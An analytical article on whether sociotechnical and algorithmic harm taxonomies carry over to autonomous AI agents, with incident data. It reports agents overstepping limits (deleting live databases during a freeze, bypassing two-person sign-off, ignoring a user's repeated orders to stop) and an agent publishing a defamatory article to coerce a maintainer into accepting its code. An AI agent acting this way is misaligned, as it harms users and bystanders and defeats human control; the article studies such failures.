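# Applying Sociotechnical and Algorithmic Harm Frameworks to Autonomous AI Agents

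## What the earlier frameworks were built to do, and what an AI agent is

An algorithmic harm is an adverse effect on people, groups or society that an algorithmic system causes or contributes to. From about 2016, researchers, companies and governments built frameworks to identify, classify and prevent such harms. They had in mind systems that scored loan applicants, recommended videos or answered questions, leaving a person or an institution to act on the result. An AI agent takes several steps toward a goal that a person has given it, using tools that change things outside it, such as a mailbox, a code base or a shopping account. Researchers disagree about how much of the earlier work applies to agents.

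### A hiring tool, and the word "sociotechnical"

One of the best-known cases of algorithmic harm from before AI agents is a recruiting program that Amazon began building in 2014, which the Reuters reporter Jeffrey Dastin described in October 2018. The program rated applicants from one to five stars. Engineers trained it on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" and those of graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers corrected for those terms but could not be sure that the program would not use other stand-ins for sex, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team.

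The program worked as intended, finding patterns in past hiring. The trouble came from the record it learned from, and the damage would have depended on what recruiters did with the stars. They reportedly looked at them without relying on them alone, so nobody knows how many women lost an interview. Researchers who take a *sociotechnical* view study a technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it, because outcomes depend on all of them. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) therefore conclude in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* that technical fixes alone cannot remedy such harms.

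### Five families of framework

The frameworks fall into five families, listed below in roughly the order they took hold, though their dates overlap a good deal. The hiring tool example shows what each family examines.

Fairness tests examine a model's outputs. The tester picks a measure and compares it between groups. One measure is the share of each group that gets a high score, and the test asks whether

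P(high score | woman) = P(high score | man).

Another, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016 under the name "equality of opportunity", looks only at the people who would in fact do the job well:

P(high score | good candidate, woman) = P(high score | good candidate, man).

The two tests can conflict. If good candidates make up a larger share of one group of applicants than of another, a perfectly accurate tool passes the second test and fails the first. The second test also requires data that employers rarely have, because they never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Both tests are easy to run once the data exist, but neither covers what happens to applicants after the tool scores them.

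A harm taxonomy is an ordered list of kinds of harm to people, which a team can go through in advance or use afterwards to classify what went wrong. From 2017, more computer scientists began to distinguish *allocative* harm (the unfair withholding of a resource or opportunity, such as a job, a loan or care) from harm to how society sees a group. Many taxonomies have a narrower scope. Shelby and colleagues found some that cover a single domain, such as online abuse, and are hard to apply to others. Lists organised around one type of model help less with a product that runs several models at once. Lists of system failures help an engineer find the fault but often don't help much in working out who gets hurt.

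An impact assessment examines a project before the system goes into use. The system's owner documents whom it may affect and how, and the answers usually create duties for the owner. In a 2019 directive, Canada's federal government made such an assessment compulsory for many of its own automated decisions. If Amazon had carried one out, the questions would have been about the plan: what the star ratings were for, whose careers they affected, and whether a rejected applicant could ask for a review.

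An auditor examines an existing system, testing how it behaves and often asking the company for records of how it was developed. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and up to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Jack Bandy's later review of such audits, summarised by Shelby and colleagues, sorted the problems into discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement.

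Ethics principles are about an organisation's conduct. Companies and governments published many of them in these years, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its own in 2019. Such principles include fairness, transparency and accountability. The hiring tool would have violated a principle of fairness, but that principle would not have specified what engineers should measure. The other families of frameworks exist partly to fill that gap.

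In practice, people combine these frameworks. An assessor needs a list of harms to work through, and an auditor looking for discrimination needs a fairness measure. A good taxonomy is therefore useful in other kinds of frameworks too, and the one by Shelby and colleagues has become a common reference point. *ECHO* (2025), a later framework for anticipating harm, adopts it and describes it as prominent and highly cited.

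### The taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues

Shelby and colleagues, most of them at Google, started from how computing researchers already described harm rather than from a theory of it. Between February and July 2022 they searched the main database of computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "representational harm", and found 85 articles after removing duplicates. They added 125 more by following citations and searching the output of professional bodies and non-profits. They then dropped 38 that did not fit or that they could not get in full, leaving 172. A little over two-thirds of these dated from 2020 to 2022.

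Two researchers then independently recorded how each text defined or framed harm, adding a new code for each new kind of harm. The team merged codes that meant the same thing ("physical injury" went into "physical harm"), clustered the rest, and named each cluster after its most cited term where there was one. They did this clustering three times. From April to September 2022, they went through the draft with four groups of practitioners, including product managers, software engineers and ethicists, and revised it in response. The result has five classes of harm and twenty sub-types.

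| Class | What happens | Sub-types | Example from the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces the subordinate standing of a social group | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating a group; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returned pictures of Black women |
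| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from marginalised groups where material well-being is at stake | Opportunity loss; economic loss | Advertisers targeted housing adverts by race, leaving minority home-seekers with fewer options |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit | Speech recognition had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
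| Interpersonal | A technology's features damage relations between people, or a person's sense of self and control | Loss of agency or social control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations | A woman who had left a controlling partner discovered that a second person was connected to her car through its app |
| Social system | The development or use of algorithmic systems has adverse effects on society at large | Information, cultural, political and civic, socio-economic and environmental harms | Financial algorithms failing at scale can set off "flash crashes" in markets |

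Some of the classes are better established than others. Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms had strong, agreed definitions in the literature, and they are closely tied to choices a developer makes, such as which training data to use or where to set a threshold. The interpersonal and social system classes emerged only while the team was sorting the harms. They depend more on context, and societal harms in particular tend to appear downstream, often with no single identifiable incident.

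The categories also overlap. When speech recognition fails on a video job application, poor service leads to a lost opportunity. The paper's summary table lists hiring discrimination under economic loss, while the text discusses résumé ranking under opportunity loss. Shelby and colleagues expect several harms to occur together, and they compare the taxonomy to an accordion that users can expand or compress to the level of detail they need. They warn against treating the list as final or using it to quantify how harmful a system is overall. They also acknowledge that the corpus is mostly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and that any checklist can narrow the range of harms its users consider.

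Their search closed in July 2022, before agents built on language models were in wide use. The practitioners judged the taxonomy applicable across machine-learning functions, which the paper lists as generation, classification, ranking and retrieval, localisation and tracking, clustering, and regression. The list does not include taking actions. The five classes may still cover what agents do, since they describe effects on people with little reference to mechanisms, but nobody had tried them on agents. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a newer taxonomy, has a separate heading for "autonomous agent risks", which it places among the concerns arising from new ways of training and deploying AI. Its twelve broad classes and 47 subdivisions are based on what social media users post about AI.

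### How an AI agent works

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that the leading companies still disagree. OpenAI stresses that an agent does tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. As a result, two research teams can evaluate quite different systems and both report results about "agents".

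Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from *workflows*, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand and the language model carries out each one. In an agent, the model chooses the next step based on what has just happened. Even so, an agent is often just a large language model, some tools, and a loop.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its developer kit, describes the cycle an agent follows. The model receives the user's request, a description of the available tools, and the session history. It then produces text, a request to use a tool, or both. The software around the model runs any requested tool and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces its next output. The cycle repeats until an output contains no tool request. In the documentation's example, a user asks in one sentence for failing software tests to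 be fixed. Over four turns, the model runs the tests through a tool and gets back three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and reports that all three now pass.

The model only produces output, and the surrounding software carries out the actions. This separation lets a developer set *permissions*, so that some tools run automatically, others are blocked, and the rest need a person's approval. The developer can also cap the number of turns or the money spent, although neither is capped by default. In the example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. Denying a tool request does not necessarily stop the agent. The model receives a message saying the request was denied and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

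The other component is *memory*, which within a session is mostly the accumulated history. Some products also keep information between sessions, so an agent can resume a task days later.

A consumer example shows how this plays out. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of 2 December 2026, describes personal agents called dots, one of whose advertised uses is to notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. Suppose the user has asked the agent to watch for price drops on recent purchases. The task might run like this:

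1. The user connects an email account and decides what the agent may do alone. This is the first chance to step in, and probably the most important, since it settles which of the later chances exist.
2. The agent searches the mailbox for receipts and stores the shop, the date and the price. Nobody approves the individual messages it opens.
3. Some days later it checks the shop's website and finds the lower price.
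4. It reads the price-match policy and works out whether the purchase qualifies. The user could pause it here, but would have to be watching.
5. It asks for approval to claim the refund. The user can refuse, or ask to see the policy.
6. It fills in the shop's form, reads the confirmation and reports back. The user can review the work, though by now the claim is with the shop.

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* confirms that users choose what a dot does on its own, review its work, and can pause it at any time. OpenAI promised a similar control for an earlier product in *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, which said the system would ask permission before "actions of consequence". Somebody has therefore decided in advance which actions count as consequential. In the refund task, the user approves the claim, but the agent reads the policy, where a mistake is more likely, before asking anyone.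 The shop's staff are never asked for approval. They are *affected third parties*, people affected by an agent's action who neither use the agent nor gave it instructions.

The same request also will not always produce the same steps. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books flights to a conference. One time it books a return flight after the final session, and the next time it books one on the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. If other agents have already acted on the booking, the user may notice the early flight only many steps later, and then has to work out which actions to undo.

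### Autonomy and agency

*Autonomy* is how much an agent does between points of human involvement. *Agency* is the degree to which a system pursues goals, plans ahead, chooses its own means and acts without a human in between. Neither term implies consciousness or moral responsibility.

People often use autonomy and agency interchangeably, but a system can have much of one and little of the other. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine an agent with high autonomy and low agency, whose only tool is a calculator and which works through sums in the background all day, unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, make a similar point about factory robots, many of which run for long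 periods without an operator but stay in the factory and affect only the product in front of them.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the model's capability. They grade it by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level of autonomy, observer. In the refund task the user is an approver. If she tells the agent to file such claims without asking, she becomes an observer, even though the model and its tools haven't changed. A single product can also span several levels. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, places features of that product at three levels: the user can take over the work, the agent can ask for feedback, and in some cases it carries on if no feedback comes.

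Whether agency and autonomy can be cleanly separated depends on how agency is defined. Feng and colleagues tie agency to the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, so giving an agent more tools raises its agency, but removing supervision does not. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) follows them and treats agency and autonomy as independent dimensions of design. Chan and colleagues build agency from four characteristics. One of these, how directly a system acts on the world without a human in the loop, is close to autonomy, so on their account removing the human makes a system somewhat more agentic. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that the field has no consensus, and uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only part of agency that its experiments vary.

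The distinction seems worth keeping for harm prevention, even though it is not sharp, because the remedies differ. Removing the agent's access to the shop's refund form limits what it can do, while adding an approval step leaves its abilities unchanged and puts a person back in the process.

### Three views of the fit

Researchers who ask whether the earlier frameworks suit such systems give three broad answers.

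- **The frameworks carry over.** Agents harm people in ways that the existing categories already describe, through the same mixture of technology and institutions, so the existing methods need applying to new cases more than they need changing.
- **The frameworks need extending.** The older work remains the right foundation, but systems that choose their own means and act over long periods bring harms and sources of harm that it did not have to deal with.
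- **The frameworks' central assumptions fail.** The older methods depend on a system that stays much the same after its assessment, a decision that someone can isolate and a person who can answer for it, and agents can take away all of these.

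## The view that existing harm frameworks carry over to agents

People who think the existing frameworks carry over to agents focus on the person harmed. Someone who loses their savings is equally poor whether a thief, a faulty formula or an AI agent moved the money. Proponents therefore expect agents to produce new examples of harm, and perhaps to change how common each kind is, but to create few new kinds.

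Proponents of this view can also argue that the causes of harm are familiar. Much of what goes wrong with agents is that they don't work properly, and researchers were writing about faulty software well before anyone connected a language model to an email account.

### Agents that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that most writing on AI ethics skips the basic question of whether a system works at all. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people it accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A debate about trading accuracy for fairness would not have helped him much, because it presumes that the system is accurate to begin with. Raji and colleagues found the same assumption among auditors of hiring tools, who mostly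 checked that protected groups passed at 80% or more of the usual rate and rarely asked whether the tool predicted anything about the job.

To see how such systems fail, they started from more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. They kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm, and sorted the failures into four groups:

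- Impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face.
- Engineering failures. The team behind an Idaho formula for disability benefits had to throw out two-thirds of its records because of errors, and built the formula on the rest. Missing safety features belong here too, as with a Nest smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave of the hand.
- Failures after deployment, when users or conditions differ from what the designers had in mind. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches.
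- Communication failures, when a seller claims more than the product can do. ScaleFactor sold small businesses AI bookkeeping that dozens of human accountants mostly did by hand.

Agent incidents fit these groups fairly easily. Two examples come from the incidents collected in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Lovable's agent, which builds web applications, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw before anyone noticed, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. This is a very traditional engineering failure. A Cursor coding agent had an access token for managing internet domains that also let it delete live data, without any warning that it could. During a routine task, the agent erased the production database of a company called PocketOS,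 including the backups, in about nine seconds. Raji and colleagues would call this a missing safety feature.

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) offers more systematic support. It examines 125 confirmed failures caused by "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Most were ordinary software faults. In 86 of them (68.8%) the skill implemented the task incorrectly, and in another 24 it put its output in the wrong place. Only two came from an agent applying a skill to a job it did not suit. However, the study selected for functional failures, so its figures don't measure what share of all harm from agents is functional. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also reprinted a taxonomy of functionality failures and applied it to general-purpose AI. It added that nobody quite knows how to design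 a representative test for a system with so many uses.

Raji and colleagues went further than this in 2022. They called the fear of humans losing control of an autonomous agent "extremely premature" because it assumes the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated objective. This objection no longer holds up well, since agents now complete long tasks from a one-sentence instruction, and in some of the worst incidents the software worked correctly at every step. The functionality argument explains harm from failed tasks better than harm from tasks that agents completed competently but nobody wanted done.

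### A coding agent and a volunteer

One such case shows how an older taxonomy applies to an agent. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the proposal because the project requires a person who understands the change to vouch for each contribution, and because he had set this task aside for newcomers.

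The agent then looked into Shambaugh's coding history and searched the web for personal information about him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Shambaugh recounts that the agent published an article, partly based on invented details, accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent replied to the rejection with a link to the article, according to *12th February 2026*, an entry on Willison's software blog (2026). The agent later apologised and carried on submitting code to other projects.

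Several of the sub-types in the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues apply:

- Reputational harm, which they list under diminished health and well-being, along with emotional harm.
- Online abuse, under technology-facilitated violence.
- Undesired inferences, under privacy violations, for the speculation about his motives.
- Misinformation, under social system harms. Shambaugh estimated in a follow-up post that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked straight to its article.

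The last of these harms got worse when the technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site admitted that an AI tool had made them up and withdrew the piece. Allocative harm may still follow if a future employer's software finds the agent's article and treats its claims as true, but there is no sign that this has happened.

This is a respectable result for a list that predates such agents. A team going through it before releasing a coding agent would have had to ask whose reputation the agent could damage, which a team thinking about code might easily overlook.

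The incident fits these sub-types better than it fits the class that most of them belong to, interpersonal harm. The examples of abuse that Shelby and colleagues give in that class have a human abuser who uses the technology, but as far as anyone knows, no human had a quarrel with Shambaugh. The classification also leaves out the purpose of the attack. The agent shamed the man who had refused its code in order to get the code accepted, which makes the episode closer to coercion than to ordinary online abuse. Nor does the taxonomy explain how a system that was supposed to write code came to publish an article about a person. Wang and colleagues, who classify how things go wrong between people and agents, put the incident under "boundary violation" because the task was to contribute code and the agent acted on a volunteer's public standing. It is a little unfair to hold this gap against Shelby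 and colleagues, who set out to classify injuries and left causes to other tools, so an assessor would need both kinds of tool.

It is also unclear how far the agent acted alone. 404 Media, in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, wrote of an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that Moltbook, a social network for such agents, contained plenty of human activity posing as AI. Shambaugh thought that a person might have ordered the attack, or that it might have resulted from the file describing the agent's personality, which the agent could edit itself, but he did not think the difference mattered much. The operator later came forward anonymously and described a setup with minimal supervision, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of Shambaugh's fourth post. Shambaugh is right that the difference hardly matters for classifying the injury, but it matters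 a lot for classifying the cause, since a person who orders a smear has misused a tool in a familiar way.

### The evidence from 695 incidents

A single case can illustrate this view but gives it only limited support. The best evidence that the older categories carry over is the study by Wang and colleagues, who say their own taxonomy does not need replacing as agents take on more work.

The researchers combined the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) with the AI Incident Database (1,505), for a total of 3,754 records in June 2026. To find those involving agents, they searched for 98 agent products by name, records the repositories had tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". That gave 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They then read the underlying press reports and excluded 255: 135 where the system was not a deployed agent, 52 where it had not caused an actual failure,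 and 68 where the failure did not arise between the agent and a person. The remaining 695 incidents cover 2016 to 2026.

Next they sorted the incidents by autonomy. In the low band, with 453 incidents, a person takes part in each contribution the system makes. In the high band, with 242, the system leads and the person delegates, approves or watches. "Agent" is defined broadly here, so the low band includes chatbots, voice assistants and image editors, many of which would not count as agents under a stricter definition. This breadth is useful for the present question because it makes the study a comparison between the older kind of system and the newer.

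The researchers derived 12 failure modes from the incidents and grouped them into three stages. An incident can belong to several modes.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low | High | A high-autonomy case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | Cursor's support agent, signing as "Sam", told customers about a one-device policy that did not exist |
| | Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | Amazon listed independent shops' goods without their knowledge, in some cases with AI-generated pictures |
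| | Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | Claude Cowork, tidying a desktop, removed a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs |
| | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | Replit's agent deleted a company's live database during an explicit freeze on changes |
| | Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | The coding agent attacked the matplotlib maintainer |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | Lovable's agent reversed a login check |
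| | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | A Cursor agent erased PocketOS's database in nine seconds |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | An Australian telecoms firm's bot kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it |
| | No effective repair | 22 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent wiped a whole drive partition while clearing one project's cache |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | Over three weeks, customers talked a Claude agent running a vending business into charging nothing |
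| | Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | A Tesla driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of his last 37 minutes on Autopilot |

Two of the researchers coded 139 of the incidents independently so that the team could measure agreement. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

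κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders' scores were good for this kind of work, at 0.95 on the autonomy band and between 0.74 and 0.93 on the modes. Of the modes, drift was the hardest to agree on.

All 12 modes appear in both the high-autonomy incidents and the others. Boundary violations make up about 38% of each group, but other shares differ widely. People had no time to intervene in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others, while dependency appeared in 2% and 11%, respectively. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of these differences because the records contain only what journalists and volunteers wrote down.

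### The same failure with more autonomy

According to the study, agents change the form a failure takes, how far it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Boundary violation shows the change in form. An Asian student asked the image editor Playground AI to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs near him, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Both systems did something their user had not asked for, but the student could discard the insulting picture, while the journalist had already paid by the time he could object.

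Failed interventions differ in a similar way. When users of the companion chatbot Replika told it to stop making sexual advances, it continued or got worse. They could not change its behaviour, but the harm was limited to the messages themselves, and they could close the app. By contrast, a Meta alignment director's OpenClaw agent began deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The messages that Willison reproduced show her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, telling it not to at 6:01, and writing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. None of this worked from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the process there. By then, more than 200 emails had been permanently deleted. The three minutes she spent arguing with the agent added to the harm because it kept working during that time.

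Whether a harm can be repaired depends partly on the system's reach and on whether its actions are reversible. Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the result, but it reappeared three days later. A correction was still possible in principle, because the false statement existed only in Copilot's output. The Antigravity agent in the table used a delete command that skips the recycle bin, so there was nothing to restore. In another incident, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list to find out what it could do. Its user asked it to put the member back, but it could not. That member had no connection with the agent or its user and no reason to know that either existed.

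Someone who holds that the frameworks carry over can accept all of this. Designers still ask whether the user can stop an action and whether anyone can undo it, though the answers are worse for agents. A critic will reply that a large enough difference in form is a difference in kind, and that a category broad enough to include both a retouched portrait and an unwanted purchase was bound to carry over. Counting the modes cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on how broad a category should be.

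### How much the finding can support

The way the researchers developed the modes gives the critic some support. They started from 200 randomly selected incidents, most of them presumably low-autonomy like the corpus as a whole, and split and merged modes over more than sixteen rounds until the definitions stopped changing. At one stage they had a separate mode for users who could not tell what an agent had access to, but they merged it into boundary violation. This kind of procedure is normal in qualitative research, but it tends to produce modes that span the whole corpus. Wang and colleagues themselves say that finding all 12 modes at both levels is a property of the taxonomy and should not be read as a claim about agents.

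The researchers ran one check that could have counted against their categories. They screened 280 of the 2,775 records their search had skipped and found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing modes. This is reassuring about the categories, but if the same rate held across all the skipped records, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, a quarter of the total. The test is also weakened because the people who wrote the definitions decided whether the new cases fitted them.

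The two autonomy bands are coarse. An agent counts as highly autonomous whether a user approves its plan before it starts or only reads a summary afterwards, though only the first user could have prevented anything. Some placements are also debatable. The high band includes GitHub Copilot suggesting lines of code that a developer accepts or declines, although the developer seems to take part in every contribution. The low band includes an Apple news alert that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final, although no user had a say in the alert. That alert is one of only six low-autonomy cases in which people had no time to intervene, so reclassifying a handful of incidents could leave only high-autonomy cases in that mode. The coders' near-perfect agreement on the bands shows that they applied the rule consistently, but it doesn't establish that the rule is right.

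Most high-autonomy incidents are recent, so part of the apparent effect of autonomy may come from newer products or from changes in what reporters find interesting. The public record over-represents severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and it rarely includes failures that companies catch internally, so none of the counts can be treated as a rate.

The study covers failures among agents only when the consequences reach people, and it excludes harms that come solely from a company's data practices. Groups of agents are probably the first place to look for a new kind of failure. Wang and colleagues suggest that a thirteenth mode is most likely to be needed for agents that act for parties with conflicting interests, but their corpus contains no such case.

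The study's largest gap for this question is that it classifies breakdowns, while the frameworks mostly classify harms, and the same kind of breakdown can cause different kinds of harm. The portrait and the eggs share a failure mode, but Shelby and colleagues would classify the first as representational harm and the second, if at all, as economic loss. The 695 incidents are therefore decent evidence that interactions between people and agents break down in familiar ways, but determining whether the resulting harms are also familiar requires a different comparison.

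### Are there any new harms?

One way to test this view is to check whether a list of harms written specifically for agents has entries that older lists lack. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published such a list in January 2026 as part of *AgentDoG*, a model that reads the record of an agent's actions and flags unsafe ones. The list contains ten kinds of real-world harm.

There are many older lists of harms. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) drew the taxonomy in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* from earlier taxonomies and the AIAAIC incidents, then tested it with crowdsourced annotators. Wang and colleagues report that it has nine types of harm. HARM66+, from Khan and Prithula's *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026), is much more detailed. It is no older than *AgentDoG*,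 but it aims to cover harm in general rather than agents in particular. The table below gives the nearest match for each of the ten harms. The matches are rough, and other people would choose some of them differently.

| *AgentDoG* | Shelby and colleagues | Khan and Prithula |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and confidentiality | Privacy violations | Surveillance and privacy |
| Financial and economic | Economic loss | Loss of money and assets |
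| Security and system integrity | No close match | Exposure to cyberattack; loss of business data |
| Physical and health | Physical harms | Bodily harm and injury |
| Psychological and emotional | Emotional harms | Mental health harm |
| Reputational and interpersonal | Reputational harms | Defamation and public shaming |
| Information and society | Information harms | Truth and knowledge manipulation |
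| Public services and resources | Partial match among social system harms | Failures of energy, water and public safety systems |
| Fairness and allocation | Representational and allocative harms | Algorithmic discrimination |
| Functional and opportunity | Service or benefit loss, if tied to identity | Operational and infrastructure harm |

Seven of the ten entries have a clear counterpart in the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, and all ten have one in HARM66+. Other work already covers the remaining three. Security specialists have long classified damage as loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Raji and colleagues wrote about harm from products that fail to do their job.

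Shelby and colleagues reviewed a literature about discrimination, so their taxonomy ties most allocative and quality-of-service harm to a person's social group. This leaves a gap for losses unrelated to identity, such as when Replit's agent deleted a founder's database. Agents that handle files and money will cause many such losses, so a team applying the taxonomy to an agent should add a heading for them. This is a small change, and Shelby and colleagues invite changes of this kind.

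HARM66+ can already accommodate harms caused by agents. Khan and Prithula report that it covers every harm in more than 1,500 AIAAIC incidents, and they also tried it on the harms in 16 works of science fiction. The attack on Shambaugh fits "defamation and public shaming" and arguably "reputational blackmail". The complete coverage is less impressive because one of the 66 entries, "AI and automation harm", seems broad enough to include almost any incident. Khan and Prithula's proposal to record how long each harm lasts and whether anyone can reverse it is more useful. Wang and colleagues found that reversibility, among other things, changes with autonomy, and an older style of list can record that change as a property of each harm without adding a category.

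Causes of harm are harder to fit into existing frameworks. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied more than 200 records from the AI Incident Database, identified six mechanisms of harm, and then tested her conclusions on a random sample of 200. Three mechanisms involve intent: harmful design, misuse and attacks on the system. The others are AI failure, failed human oversight, and "integration harm", which is unintended damage from using a system in a particular setting. She also found that harm so far is only weakly related to model capability, and that many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. These findings support the view that agents do not need a separate theory, at least for the period her incidents cover.

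Hoffmann's mechanisms apply to agents, though sometimes nobody has the facts needed to tell which ones are involved. The attack on Shambaugh is misuse if the operator ordered it. Otherwise, it is an AI failure or a failure of oversight, and probably both, since Hoffmann allows several mechanisms to operate at once.

They are also coarse. Misreading instructions, skipping a step in a procedure and giving the right tool the wrong settings all count as AI failures, though an engineer would fix them in different places. *AgentDoG* separates these failures by using three lists: one of ten harms, one of where a risk comes from and one of how the agent goes wrong. The last two lists include entries that make little sense for a system that only scores or answers, such as malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description, or an agent that spends money without checking first.

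## The view that the frameworks must be extended for agency

Researchers who want to extend the earlier frameworks start from failures that only a system acting through tools can have. They also ask what else gets worse or becomes possible as a system gains agency.

Chan and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2023, addressing researchers who study algorithmic fairness and accountability. They objected to an assumption they often found in that field, that a computer system's designers control what it does. Even bug-free software can reach its goal in a way nobody foresaw. They called this property agency, but insisted that people remain responsible for the results.

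### Four characteristics of agency

Chan and colleagues describe agency in terms of four characteristics, which increase it most in combination. Their example is a literature review, which a researcher can do with a search engine or hand to a system that needs only the topic. The table grades both systems on each characteristic. The grades are rough, and Chan and colleagues do not grade either system.

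| Characteristic | The degree to which | Search engine | Agent given only the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | the system can achieve a goal without concrete instructions on how | Low: the user writes every query and picks the papers | High: the agent chooses the queries and the papers |
| Directness of impact | its actions affect the world with no human in between | Low: a list of results does nothing until somebody reads it | Somewhat higher: the agent writes the review, though a person still reads it |
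| Goal-directedness | it acts as if its designers built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective | Moderate: it ranks pages by a measure of relevance | Higher: every step serves the finished review |
| Long-term planning | its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead | Very low: each search more or less stands alone | Higher: one paper's bibliography decides what it looks up next |

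Suppose the agent tends to skip papers from smaller universities. A researcher using the search engine would at least have scrolled past those papers, but the agent's user never sees what it rejected. One incomplete review does little damage. But if thousands of researchers rely on the same agent, the neglected authors lose citations, even though they never used the agent themselves. Later reviews that find papers through citations then neglect these authors further.

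The definition of goal-directedness fits today's agents less well than the other three definitions do. A "quantifiable objective" suits reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, but the goal of an agent today is usually a sentence that somebody typed. An assessor probably has to ask both what the user requested and what the developer trained the model to maximise, because differences between the two can cause problems.

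### The harms they expected

Chan and colleagues put systemic and delayed harms first. A systemic harm is "pervasively embedded in society", and a delayed harm appears some time after its cause. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States, although each rent it suggested was a small decision. They also worry about recommender systems that learn to maximise engagement over long periods. Such a system has an incentive to change what its users want if that makes them easier to keep engaged. Researchers have modelled how this could happen.

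The next harm is collective disempowerment, in which a community loses its capacity to decide how to govern itself. It could give up power openly, for instance by letting a system set tax policy. It could also lose power gradually, as separate groups each hand over some function because the system is cheaper, and none thinks its own contribution to the risk is large enough to worry about. Getting the power back might be difficult because explaining one decision does not explain the long plan it belongs to. Chan and colleagues borrow the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that political authority loses its legitimacy when the people under it cannot learn the reasons for what it does.

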